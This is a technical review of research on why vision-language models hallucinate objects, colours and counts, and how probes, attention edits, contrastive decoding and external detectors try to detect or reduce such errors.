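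In a small experiment from July 2026, LLaVA-1.5-7B was asked whether images contained a lamp, and it said "yes" for all 39 images with a lamp and all 39 without one. The visual tokens nevertheless held some evidence that the lamp was absent. The Jacobian lens, a method from Anthropic, ranks words by how much more likely a small change in a hidden state would make them, averaged over many inputs. It gave objects in the image a median rank of 16 out of 32,000 vocabulary entries, compared with 111 for the absent lamp. The ordinary logit lens gave similar results. When the model had to choose between the absent lamp and an object in the image, it chose correctly 75 out of 78 times.

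The two questions differ in difficulty, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that the model has the evidence and ignores it. To choose between a lamp and a dog, a model only has to find which has more support, but to answer "no", it has to decide that the support for a lamp is too weak. The question also came before the image, so it could change the visual tokens, and absent objects that the question did not mention had a much lower median rank of 430. The experiment covers one model and 13 kinds of object. Its result is also extreme, since the same model wrongly said "yes" to only 12% of the absent objects in Jayakumar and Thilak's counts for adversarial POPE.

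### Images that contradict expectation

Objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana, allow a cleaner test than absent objects, because researchers can follow the words for both the visible and the expected answer through the layers. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested ten VLMs on 493 pictures of such objects. They applied the logit lens to the last token and looked for the layer from which the visible colour ("blue") consistently scored higher than the expected one ("yellow"). On average, this happened between 36% and 71% of the way through the network, depending on the model. In the last layer, the visible colour scored higher in 58% to 96% of cases. Larger versions mostly did better, with InternVL2 rising from 58% at 8 billion parameters to 87% at 26 billion.

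To find out whether the remaining cases were failures of vision, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues measured the distance between the hidden states for the altered picture and those for a normal picture of the same object, somewhat before the visible colour took the lead. If the model had missed the blue, this distance should be smaller when "yellow" won. But the average distance when "blue" won was between 0.81 and 1.20 times the distance when "yellow" won, and neither was consistently larger. Linear probes also did about equally well in both groups. The researchers concluded that the errors come from arbitration, meaning how the model weighs the two signals, and not from perception.

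The comparison has a weakness because it defines errors by which word scores highest in the last layer under the researchers' scoring method. By that definition, InternVL2-8B was right in 58% of cases and Qwen2-VL-7B in 75%. In a later experiment on 293 of the same pictures, the unmodified models had accuracies of 83.6% and 88.4% respectively, so the two measures are evidently not equivalent. If many of the supposed errors were right answers, the two groups would look alike for that reason alone. The distance also reflects any difference between two pictures, not just colour, and the researchers acknowledge that probes for specific attributes would be a more targeted test.

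They also found that, across seven models, the size of the visible colour's lead in the last layer predicted success (a correlation of 0.85), while the distance between hidden states did not (0.20). The first correlation adds little, since success means having a lead in the last layer. Their patching results are better evidence that the visual tokens control the answer. Copying in the normal colour causes the error, but this doesn't explain why the error happens in an unmodified model.

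In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) used the same collection to look for the attention heads that carry the prior. They asked two questions about each altered picture. For a blue strawberry, they might ask what colour this strawberry is ("blue") and what colour strawberries usually are ("red"). The models did well on the first question but often answered "blue" to the second as well. This is the reverse of the error that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues studied.

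Lietzow and colleagues kept the pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly. They copied the output of one attention head at a time, at the last token, from the run on one question into the run on the other. Only 2.5% to 4.8% of heads had a clear effect, most of them in the second half of the network. The researchers then zeroed all the heads that had carried the answer from one run to the other.

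| Model | Accuracy on "usually", altered picture | "Usually" answers that changed without the heads | "Here" answers that changed without the heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 17.7% | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.7% | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 21.7% | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma-3B | 32.4% | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma-10B | 44.6% | 88.7% | 1.7% |

The researchers conclude that the models follow the image by default and need a small set of heads to answer from stored knowledge. Some of these heads control what the model reads. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, they shift about a fifth of their attention from the image to the text when the question contains the word "usually". A few later heads directly raise the score of the colour word. The researchers found nearly the same heads with a different set of odd pictures, such as a snowplow clearing sand, although only 17 to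 33 examples per model were usable.

These heads may respond to the word "usually" rather than to knowledge about strawberries. Without them, a model might treat both questions as questions about the picture, which would produce the same table. Lietzow and colleagues selected other heads by changing the picture and keeping the question fixed. Removing those heads changed between 1.8% and 40.6% of the answers about the picture, so following the image also depends partly on particular heads. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) identified 20 such heads in Gemma 3. They gave patches over the unusual object a median of 4.4 times as much attention as the background, while random heads showed no such difference.

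Lietzow and colleagues analysed only correct answers, so their results don't show that the same heads make a model call a blue banana yellow. A direct test would remove the heads in cases where the model makes this mistake and check whether the answer changes to "blue". The two studies do agree that a clearly visible colour usually determines the answer when the question is about the picture.

Missing parts may be harder for models than odd colours, because nothing visible competes with the expectation that the part is there. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) reports that even capable current models often describe an essential part of an object as visible when that part has been removed from the picture. The benchmark tests only answers, so it can't show whether the models fail to detect that the part is missing or detect it and still answer according to the expectation.

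### When the prompt contains the error

A user can also supply the false information. *When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) compares this with other sources of error by asking four questions about each of 3,000 MSCOCO photographs. Three ask whether an object is there: one that is present, a random one that is absent, and a plausible one that is absent. The fourth assumes the plausible object is there, such as "What is the color of the chair?" when there is no chair. A model answers correctly only if it rejects that assumption.

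| Model | Present object | Random absent object | Plausible absent object | False assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6% | 94.1% | 64.9% | 41.6% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5% | 85.6% | 61.2% | 29.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5% | 97.9% | 86.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0% | 97.2% | 81.5% | 64.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8% | 91.1% | 54.6% | 6.3% |

Khayatan and colleagues attribute the drop for plausible objects to learned associations, because the models do well on present and random objects. But plausible objects can also be easier to confuse with something in the picture. In their example of a baseball scene, the object detector used to build the benchmark detected a baseball cap that a later check ruled out. The further drop for false assumptions is harder to attribute to vision, since the object and the image stay the same and only the wording changes.

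*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces this effect inside three models. The researchers kept only images whose objects a model could count correctly, then asked the model to describe more objects than the image showed, such as four waterlilies when there were three. With two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number. With more than four, they followed the prompt in up to 80% to 90% of cases. One model described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine.

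The researchers then replaced each attention head's output with its average, one head at a time, and selected the three or ten heads per model for which this most often restored the right count. The table shows the effect of replacing the outputs of these heads together.

| Model | Prompt's number, before | Prompt's number, after | True number, before | True number, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 42.6% | 1.4% | 45.7% | 77.8% |
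| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.5% | 3.2% | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 64.1% | 10.2% | 30.5% | 70.9% |

Removing random heads from the same layers had only a small effect. Removing the selected heads also reduced colour errors. When the prompt mentioned the wrong colour, such as purple for a yellow banana, the share of answers that accepted the error fell from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision, and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro.

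Many of these heads are in the first layer, and LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL have the same top two heads. Both models use the same language model but different encoders, so the copying probably comes from the language model. The models could still repeat a sentence on request without these heads, so they had not simply lost the ability to copy text.

The models had the visual evidence, because they had counted correctly when asked directly, but its strength still mattered. They began to follow the prompt above four objects, where they were also less confident in their counts. Across individual images, the correlation between low confidence and following the prompt was only moderate in two models and weak in LLaVA-OneVision. Removing the heads changed POPE accuracy by at most one point, so these heads do not explain ordinary wrong answers about absent objects.

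### Which cause fits which error

The evidence that the language side is responsible for a hallucination is most complete when the prompt contains the error. When a prompt gives the wrong number of objects, the models still have the right count, but a few attention heads pass on the wrong one. Removing those heads mostly restores the right answer.

A combination of causes best explains why a caption mentions an absent object. The preceding words favour an object that often appears with those already present, and a few image patches often add support. In the examples from Che, Liu and colleagues, the papaya is a good candidate for a false visual signal, while the baseball probably came from association. Weak attention to the image accompanies many of these errors, but nobody has shown that it causes them.

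Wrong "yes" answers depend partly on how readily a model agrees, which varies between models. Genpei Zhang sorted errors by whether the visual evidence was missing, present but disconnected from the answer, or overridden by the model's usual bias. For Qwen and InternVL3 models, which say "yes" too rarely, a prompt that countered the bias improved results on the overridden cases by about 17 to 20 points. LLaVA, which says "yes" too often, improved instead when the answer found in its middle layers was strengthened. The sorting relies partly on logit-lens readings that may favour "yes" regardless of the image, so the error labels are less reliable than the finding that different fixes helped different models.

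When a model reports a clearly visible object's usual colour instead of its actual colour, the most plausible cause is that a prior overrides the visual evidence, though the comparison of hidden states used to support this explanation is weaker evidence than it first appears. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that suppressing the prior can remove a useful inference when the image is ambiguous. If a traffic light is too blurred to show its colour, the model's best evidence may be the position of the lit lamp and the knowledge that red is at the top.

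## Can these findings detect and reduce hallucinations?

A correction for one cause of hallucination can do harm when the cause is different, so it helps to know first which answers are likely to be wrong. If a probe could flag those answers, the system could decline to respond or pass the question to a stronger model.

### Predicting a hallucination before the first word

Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026), in *HALP*, tried to predict hallucinations before a model produced any text. They had eight VLMs answer 10,000 questions about images from six benchmarks, including POPE and AMBER. GPT-4 compared each answer with the correct one and labelled the hallucinations. On a sample of 200 answers, its labels agreed with those of human experts 97% of the time. The researchers then trained small neural networks to predict the label from one of three vectors: the average of the encoder's patch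 vectors, the hidden state of the last visual token, or the hidden state of the last token of the question. The table gives the AUC for five of the VLMs, with both hidden states taken from the language model's final layer.

| Model | Encoder average | Last visual token | Last token of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Molmo-7B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
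| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| FastVLM-7B | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

The other three models also reached about 0.90 at the last token, so FastVLM is the exception.

The encoder column is odd because the encoder never receives the question. A probe that scores 0.79 from the image alone must have learned which kinds of image go with errors. The models hallucinated on 47% of the questions about video sequences but only 7% of those about attributes, so recognising the kind of question already helps a lot in predicting errors. A probe on the last token could use the same shortcut. In three models, its AUC was already 0.86 at the earliest layer tested, where the model has hardly begun to combine the image with the question.

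Results within one kind of question avoid most of this problem, but they are mixed. The average AUC was 0.86 for attributes, 0.69 for questions about knowledge and identity, and 0.46 for video sequences, which is no better than guessing. The last token therefore holds information about individual answers, at least for some tasks. Kogilathota and colleagues tested the probes on a held-out fifth of the same six benchmarks used for training, so nobody knows how well they would do on a new one. A probe trained on the text of the question alone would be a useful control.

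Even a probe with a good AUC raises many false alarms, because most answers are right. Molmo-7B hallucinated on about 127 of every 1,000 questions. At the threshold that Kogilathota and colleagues chose, the probe caught 80% of these, or 102, but it also flagged 86 answers without hallucinations. If the system refused all 188 flagged questions, the share of hallucinations among the remaining answers would fall from 12.7% to about 3%. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the threshold was chosen on the test questions. The probe takes 10 to 15 milliseconds per question, less than 1% of the time needed to generate a 100-token answer.

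### Scoring an object from the visual tokens

Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, use a score that needs no training. They apply the logit lens to every visual token at every layer and keep the highest probability that the object's name receives anywhere:

internal confidence of an object = max over layers and visual tokens of P(object's name)

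If no visual token at any layer resembles a bench, the score for "bench" should be low. The table compares this score with the probability that the model gave the word when it wrote its caption. It shows how well each measure separated real objects from hallucinated ones in captions of MSCOCO photographs.

| Model | AUC, probability in caption | AUC, internal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 0.55 | 0.83 |
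| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Cambrian-1-8B | 0.73 | 0.83 |

The score has no training set to overfit, but all these photographs come from one collection, and the researchers used a different threshold for each model. The score also depends on wording, because visual tokens over a person often decode to a more specific word, such as "skier" or "girl". "Person" can therefore get a low score even when the photograph shows one.

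### Attention or hidden states

A sharp attention map did not predict a correct answer in the three models tested in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026), although people often take one as a sign of reliability. Across 3,090 answers, correctness did not correlate with how concentrated the attention on the image was (−0.012) or how many separate bright spots it had (0.001). Masking the most attended 30% of patches still lowered accuracy by 8 points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11 in PaliGemma, so the models did rely on the patches they attended to.

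The next table compares ways of predicting whether an answer to an adversarial POPE question is right (AUC).

| Predictor | LLaVA-1.5-7B | PaliGemma-3B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness of attention | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Confidence in the output | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Probe on one hidden state | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

Hidden states clearly do better here, but sharpness is a crude summary of attention, especially in models where a few sink tokens receive much of it. Mann and colleagues trained a classifier on attention from all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5, and it reached 0.73. So attention contains some information about errors, though it isn't visible in an attention map.

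The two highest figures need replication. If the researchers split their 1,000 POPE questions as they describe, the test set had 200 questions, and Qwen2-VL, with an accuracy of 87.4%, would have got only about 25 of them wrong. With other benchmarks included, the probe beat output confidence in 7 of 12 comparisons. For PaliGemma on VQAv2, a set of general questions about photographs, output confidence scored 0.89 and the probe 0.80. Mann and colleagues also report conflicting results for switching off single neurons, so their account of which neurons matter is less certain than their comparison of predictors. Sampling ten answers is safer where a probe has not been shown to work, but it takes ten times as much computing.

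### Subtracting an absent object

Once a score has identified a suspicious object, the next step is to remove it. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues do this by editing the visual tokens. They run the object's name through the language model, save its hidden state t, and subtract that direction from the hidden state h of every visual token that points partly the same way:

h′ = h − α · (h · t / ‖t‖²) · t, if h · t > 0

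Setting α = 1 removes the token's component along t. The edit for LLaVA-1.5 uses α = 3.5 at layer 19, which reverses the component and makes it 2.5 times as large as before, so the model gets evidence that the bench is absent rather than no evidence.

They first tested the edit on objects they knew were hallucinated. Editing out one object at a time removed it from LLaVA's caption in 86% of cases. The same edit removed a real object in only 7% of cases, so hallucinated objects seem to have much weaker support in the visual tokens. Subtracting the direction of an unrelated word would have been a useful control, because any disturbance might remove a weakly supported object.

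Trying to edit out all of an image's hallucinated objects at once removed 73% of them, but the number of hallucinated objects in 5,000 captions fell by only 23%, from 4,372 to 3,348. If both figures count the same objects, the edited captions contained about 2,160 new hallucinations. In one example, InstructBLIP's description of a coastline lost its boats and people but gained several cars. The number of real objects hardly changed, going from 15,053 to 15,061.

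In practice, nobody knows in advance which objects are hallucinated, so the researchers used the internal confidence score to identify them. On 500 other photographs, the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with a hallucinated object (CHAIRs) fell from 52.4% to 42.0%. (The headings of the two CHAIR scores seem to be swapped in the paper's table, and these figures assume so.) The 52.4% baseline used beam search, which keeps several candidate captions and picks the best. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next word, scored 49.2%, so part of the gain depends on the choice of baseline. In LLaVA-NeXT, CHAIRs fell from 23.8% to 17.2%, and the captions mentioned as many real objects as before. The method needs no training, but it has to score the candidate objects before it can edit the visual tokens.

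### Contrastive decoding

Another group of methods targets the language prior. Contrastive decoding runs the model twice at each step, once with the image and once with a degraded version, and combines the logits:

new logit = (1 + α) × logit with image − α × logit with degraded image

Suppose α is 1 and the caption so far is "a plate of food with". "Fork" has a logit of 5 with either image, and "broccoli" has 4.5 with the real image but 1.5 with the degraded one. The new logits are 5 for "fork" and 7.5 for "broccoli", so the model now writes "broccoli". (These numbers are invented.)

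*Do We Really Need External Tools to Mitigate Hallucinations?* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the second run roughly doubles the computation and that the degraded image may change the logits in ways unrelated to the missing evidence. If the degraded image still shows that the scene is a kitchen, the method also subtracts some real evidence along with the prior.

The best-known version is visual contrastive decoding (VCD). Three groups with methods of their own also tested VCD on LLaVA-1.5's captions, and found little benefit:

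- Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention Distribution to Information Flow for Hallucination Mitigation*, found that CHAIRs rose from 54.6% to 59.8%. Recall, the share of annotated objects that the captions mention, also rose, from 72.6% to 75.6%.
- Saini, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, found that CHAIRs fell from 52.8% to 51.6%, with almost no change in recall.
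- Tang, Zhuang and colleagues, in *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important*, got 20% with and without VCD, using short captions.

In Tang and colleagues' test, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's F1 on adversarial POPE from 73.5 to 78.2. Beam search alone also gave 78.2, so VCD's degraded image may have contributed nothing. The three weak results on captions may partly reflect poor tuning, since groups that propose a method have little reason to tune its competitors. They are still a poor record for a method that doubles the computation.

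Qin and colleagues' alternative, SIRA, keeps the image intact. The model processes the image and text together up to a middle layer, then splits into two branches, one of which can no longer attend to the visual tokens. Only the later layers run twice, so splitting halfway takes about 1.5 times the computation of an ordinary run. SIRA raised accuracy on POPE by 4.9 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 5.4 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over three photo collections and three ways of choosing absent objects.

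SIRA's contrast doesn't amplify visual information that the query tokens absorbed before the split, because both branches contain it. SIRA should therefore help most when the last token gets visual information directly from the image tokens in later layers, and less with questions about spatial relations.

### Redirecting attention

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues propose making models attend less to the image. They estimated where visual information ends up by multiplying attention weights through the layers, and found that over 80% of it had moved into the text tokens by the end. The text tokens received only about a fifth of the attention, and the researchers blame hallucinations partly on this mismatch. The 80% figure is rough because the calculation leaves out the value vectors and assumes that attention contributes half of every hidden state.

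To redirect attention, they select heads that already concentrate on a few text tokens and blend those heads' weights into the others:

new weights = (weights + ω × target weights) / (1 + ω)

Because this also strengthens the language prior, they add a form of contrastive decoding that uses a different image instead of a degraded one. The "balanced" setting starts at layer 9 with ω = 0.5, and the "focused" setting starts at layer 5 with ω = 4. The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5.

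| Method | Maximum length in tokens | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 512 | 54.6% | 16.4% | 72.6% |
| Contrast with another image only | 512 | 43.8% | 11.7% | 75.0% |
| Contrast and redirection, balanced | 512 | 34.8% | 9.0% | 68.3% |
| Contrast and redirection, focused | 512 | 17.8% | 5.5% | 56.9% |
| Ordinary model, short captions | 64 | 24.4% | 8.9% | 56.6% |

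More than half of the balanced setting's gain in CHAIRs comes from the contrast with another image, which loses no real objects from the captions. The focused setting has by far the lowest hallucination rate, but its captions mention a fifth fewer real objects than before. Stopping the ordinary model after 64 tokens (last row) gives the same recall as the focused setting and most of its improvement in CHAIRs, without changing the model and with less computation. The focused setting is still somewhat better than a short caption, but by much less than a comparison with the first row suggests.

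VisFlow, a method from Tang and colleagues, changes attention in the opposite direction. It multiplies attention from the text to the most prominent visual tokens and reduces attention to the preceding text and to the system prompt, the fixed instructions at the start of the input. It adds little computation because it needs no second run of the model. In captions of up to 64 tokens, LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRs fell from 20% to 15% while recall rose from 59.1% to 63.1%.

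On adversarial POPE, F1 rose from 73.5 to 84.4, but the baseline is suspiciously low, since Jayakumar and Thilak got 82.2 from the same unmodified model. The best settings also differed between benchmarks. Tang and colleagues multiplied attention to sink tokens by 20 for POPE and by 0.4 for captions, so a user would have to know the type of task in advance.

Two methods that change attention in opposite directions can both reduce hallucinations, so an improvement from either is weak evidence for the explanation behind it. Boosting only the last token's attention to the image strengthens only the direct route, and would do little for spatial relations, which mostly reach the answer through the query tokens. VisFlow and the VELens-guided correction also boost the query tokens' attention, which avoids this problem. But neither can help if the visual tokens themselves are misleading, as when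 the tokens over a papaya decode to "apple".

### Highlighting the evidence in the image

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, leave the model's attention alone and use it to edit the picture. They found that later layers attend more to the region with the answer than to the rest of the image, even when the model answers wrongly. Their method, VEA, turns that attention into a mask:

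1. Use about 100 images with marked evidence to find the tenth of the layers whose attention best matches the marked regions. This is necessary only once per model.
2. Run the model on a new question and average the attention of those layers for each patch.
3. If a patch scores more than ten times as high as each of its neighbours, replace its score with their average, since isolated peaks are usually noise.
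4. Blur the resulting map so that it has no hard edges.
5. Darken the image where the score e is low, using new pixel = (0.5 + 0.5e) × old pixel.
6. Ask the question again with the new image.

VEA raised the share of exactly correct answers by an average of 5.7 points across eight models on four benchmarks that require reading text in documents and photographs. For example, the share rose from 73.4% to 78.4% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 69.3% to 75.3% in Gemma-3-27B. Simply telling the models to look at the evidence changed the score by less than one point. VEA requires a second run on the edited image, and these benchmarks don't measure whether darkening the background makes a model overlook real objects.

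Because of a memory problem, the researchers used Qwen2.5-VL's attention to make the masks for the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models. The largest gain, 11.1 points in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, therefore doesn't show that this model had found the evidence itself. The Qwen and Gemma models used masks made from their own attention and still gained 4.6 to 6.5 points.

Even those gains don't prove that the models had already encoded the answer and failed to use it, because the edited picture goes through the vision encoder again. With less clutter, the encoder may produce better vectors for the text. A model can attend to the right line of a receipt and still be unable to read the digits. Applying the same mask to the visual tokens after the encoder would distinguish between the two explanations.

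### Removing directions shared with text

Saini, Jha and colleagues blame the visual tokens rather than attention. In their account, training pulls visual tokens towards the representations of text, which adds a bias that is much the same for every image and hides visual detail. They take the token vectors of many captions and use principal component analysis to find the directions in which these vary most. Then they remove the first k directions from each visual token:

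v′ = v − sum over i from 1 to k of ((v − m) · uᵢ) uᵢ

Here m is the average text vector and each uᵢ is one of the directions, with length 1. Unlike subtracting an absent object, this edit is the same for every image, needs no list of objects suspected of being hallucinated, and adds almost no computation.

| Model | POPE | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary | 87.3 | 35.2% | 10.4% | 67.1% |
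| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, directions removed | 88.4 | 29.8% | 8.2% | 67.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, ordinary | 82.8 | 52.8% | 15.8% | 77.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, directions removed | 83.8 | 45.6% | 13.0% | 75.1% |

The edit improves captions moderately and, in Qwen2.5-VL, does so without removing mentions of real objects. It offers the best trade-off of the edits, although a one-point gain on POPE is too small to rely on.

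The explanation is less certain than the result. To support it, Saini and colleagues trained linear probes to find 80 kinds of object in the visual tokens, and the probes did better at every layer after the removal. That fits the idea of hidden detail, but removing a few dominant directions can also make a probe easier to train. Removing equally dominant directions unrelated to text would test whether the link with language matters. The explanation must also be consistent with Venhoff and colleagues' finding that LLaVA's visual tokens are almost perpendicular to the input vectors for words. Both can be true if the overlap with text is confined to a few shared directions that carry little information about any particular word.

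### What a better score on POPE means

The reported gains on POPE from several of these methods may not mean that the models use the image better. *Seeing without Looking* found that deleting a random 75% of the visual tokens lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by only about 3%. Two larger models showed no steady decline, and did slightly better with a quarter of the tokens deleted.

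The models still use the image, since without one they score close to chance. LLaVA-1.5 has 144 visual tokens left after the deletion, and a random selection usually includes some from any object of reasonable size. Replacing random tokens also had almost no effect in Neo and colleagues' experiments. The problem is that a coarse impression of the scene is enough to answer most POPE questions, so a method could destroy a lot of fine detail and still keep its score.

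More targeted edits to the image expose errors that the ordinary score misses. The researchers took POPE questions about objects that were present and blacked out either the object's exact shape or a box around it. In a separate test, they used an image generator to replace the object with something unrelated. The table shows how often the models still answered "yes".

| Model | Original | Outline blacked out | Box blacked out | Object replaced |
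|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |

A black shape can still be recognisable as a chair, so "yes" is sometimes a reasonable answer in the second column of figures. The "yes" answers in the last column are harder to justify, although a few may be right if a second object of the same kind remained in the picture. Changing the images narrowed the gap between the log probabilities of "yes" and "no" even when the answer stayed the same, so reporting that gap would make POPE more sensitive.

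A model can also score higher on POPE by answering "no" more often, which was a concern with pathway suppression. A convincing test of a new method would therefore report wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers separately, and include images with the object removed.

### Does reinforcement learning improve perception?

The methods so far change a trained model while it runs. Training can also change how a model uses visual information, as the experiments on comparison heads showed. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied what reinforcement learning changes. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on four multi-step tasks, such as crossing a grid without falling into a hole, and rewarded it mainly for success. Its success rate on the grid task rose from 16% to 78%.

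The model's accuracy on questions about single images from these tasks, such as how many holes there are, also improved by up to about 11 points. Fine-tuning on examples of expert play did not bring this improvement. To locate the change, the researchers trained probes at intervals during the reinforcement learning. The probes' accuracy on the number of holes stayed between 66% and 69% at the encoder's output, but rose from 81% to 92% in a middle layer of the language model.

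Attention to the image increased only slightly, from 0.340 to 0.358 times the average attention per token for each visual token. The researchers also added a constant to the attention scores of visual tokens in the untrained model, by default in the second half of the layers. This reproduced part of the gain in answering questions, so attention is one cause of the improvement but not the only one.

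"Not how to perceive" is a fair description of the encoder, with some reservations. Even before training, the probe in the language model did better than the one at the encoder, so the encoder's output must have contained information that its probe couldn't extract. Training could have improved that information without the probe detecting it. If perception includes working out the number of holes from the visual tokens, the language model did get better at it. The tasks were simple and mostly artificial, and the study did not measure hallucination in captions.

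### Checking the answer with another model

External verification leaves the VLM's internals alone and checks its claims with a separate vision model. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models*, use an object detector that accepts any phrase and returns matching regions with scores. A single query is unreliable, because the score depends on the wording and a background texture can trigger a false match. They therefore send four versions, such as "bench" and "a photo of bench", and check whether the scores are high and whether the best matches fall in the same place:

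verification score = √(support across wordings × agreement on location)

If support is 0.9 but agreement is only 0.1, the score is 0.3, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. For captions, the method filters out low-scoring objects. For yes/no questions, it uses the score to adjust the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits.

On 500 MSCOCO photographs, LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIRs fell from 49.4% to 32.8% and CHAIRi from 13.8% to 8.2%. Accuracy on adversarial POPE rose by 3.2 points. Captions improved more than they did with most of the internal edits, and the improvement doesn't depend on knowing why the model made the mistake. Filtering captions needs only the text and the image, so it would also work with closed models.

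The method needs four detector queries for every object mentioned, and the detector can make mistakes. If it misses a small bench that is in the image, the filter removes a correct statement. The method also checks only whether an object exists. It can confirm that there is a traffic light at the junction, but it would not catch a red light described as green.
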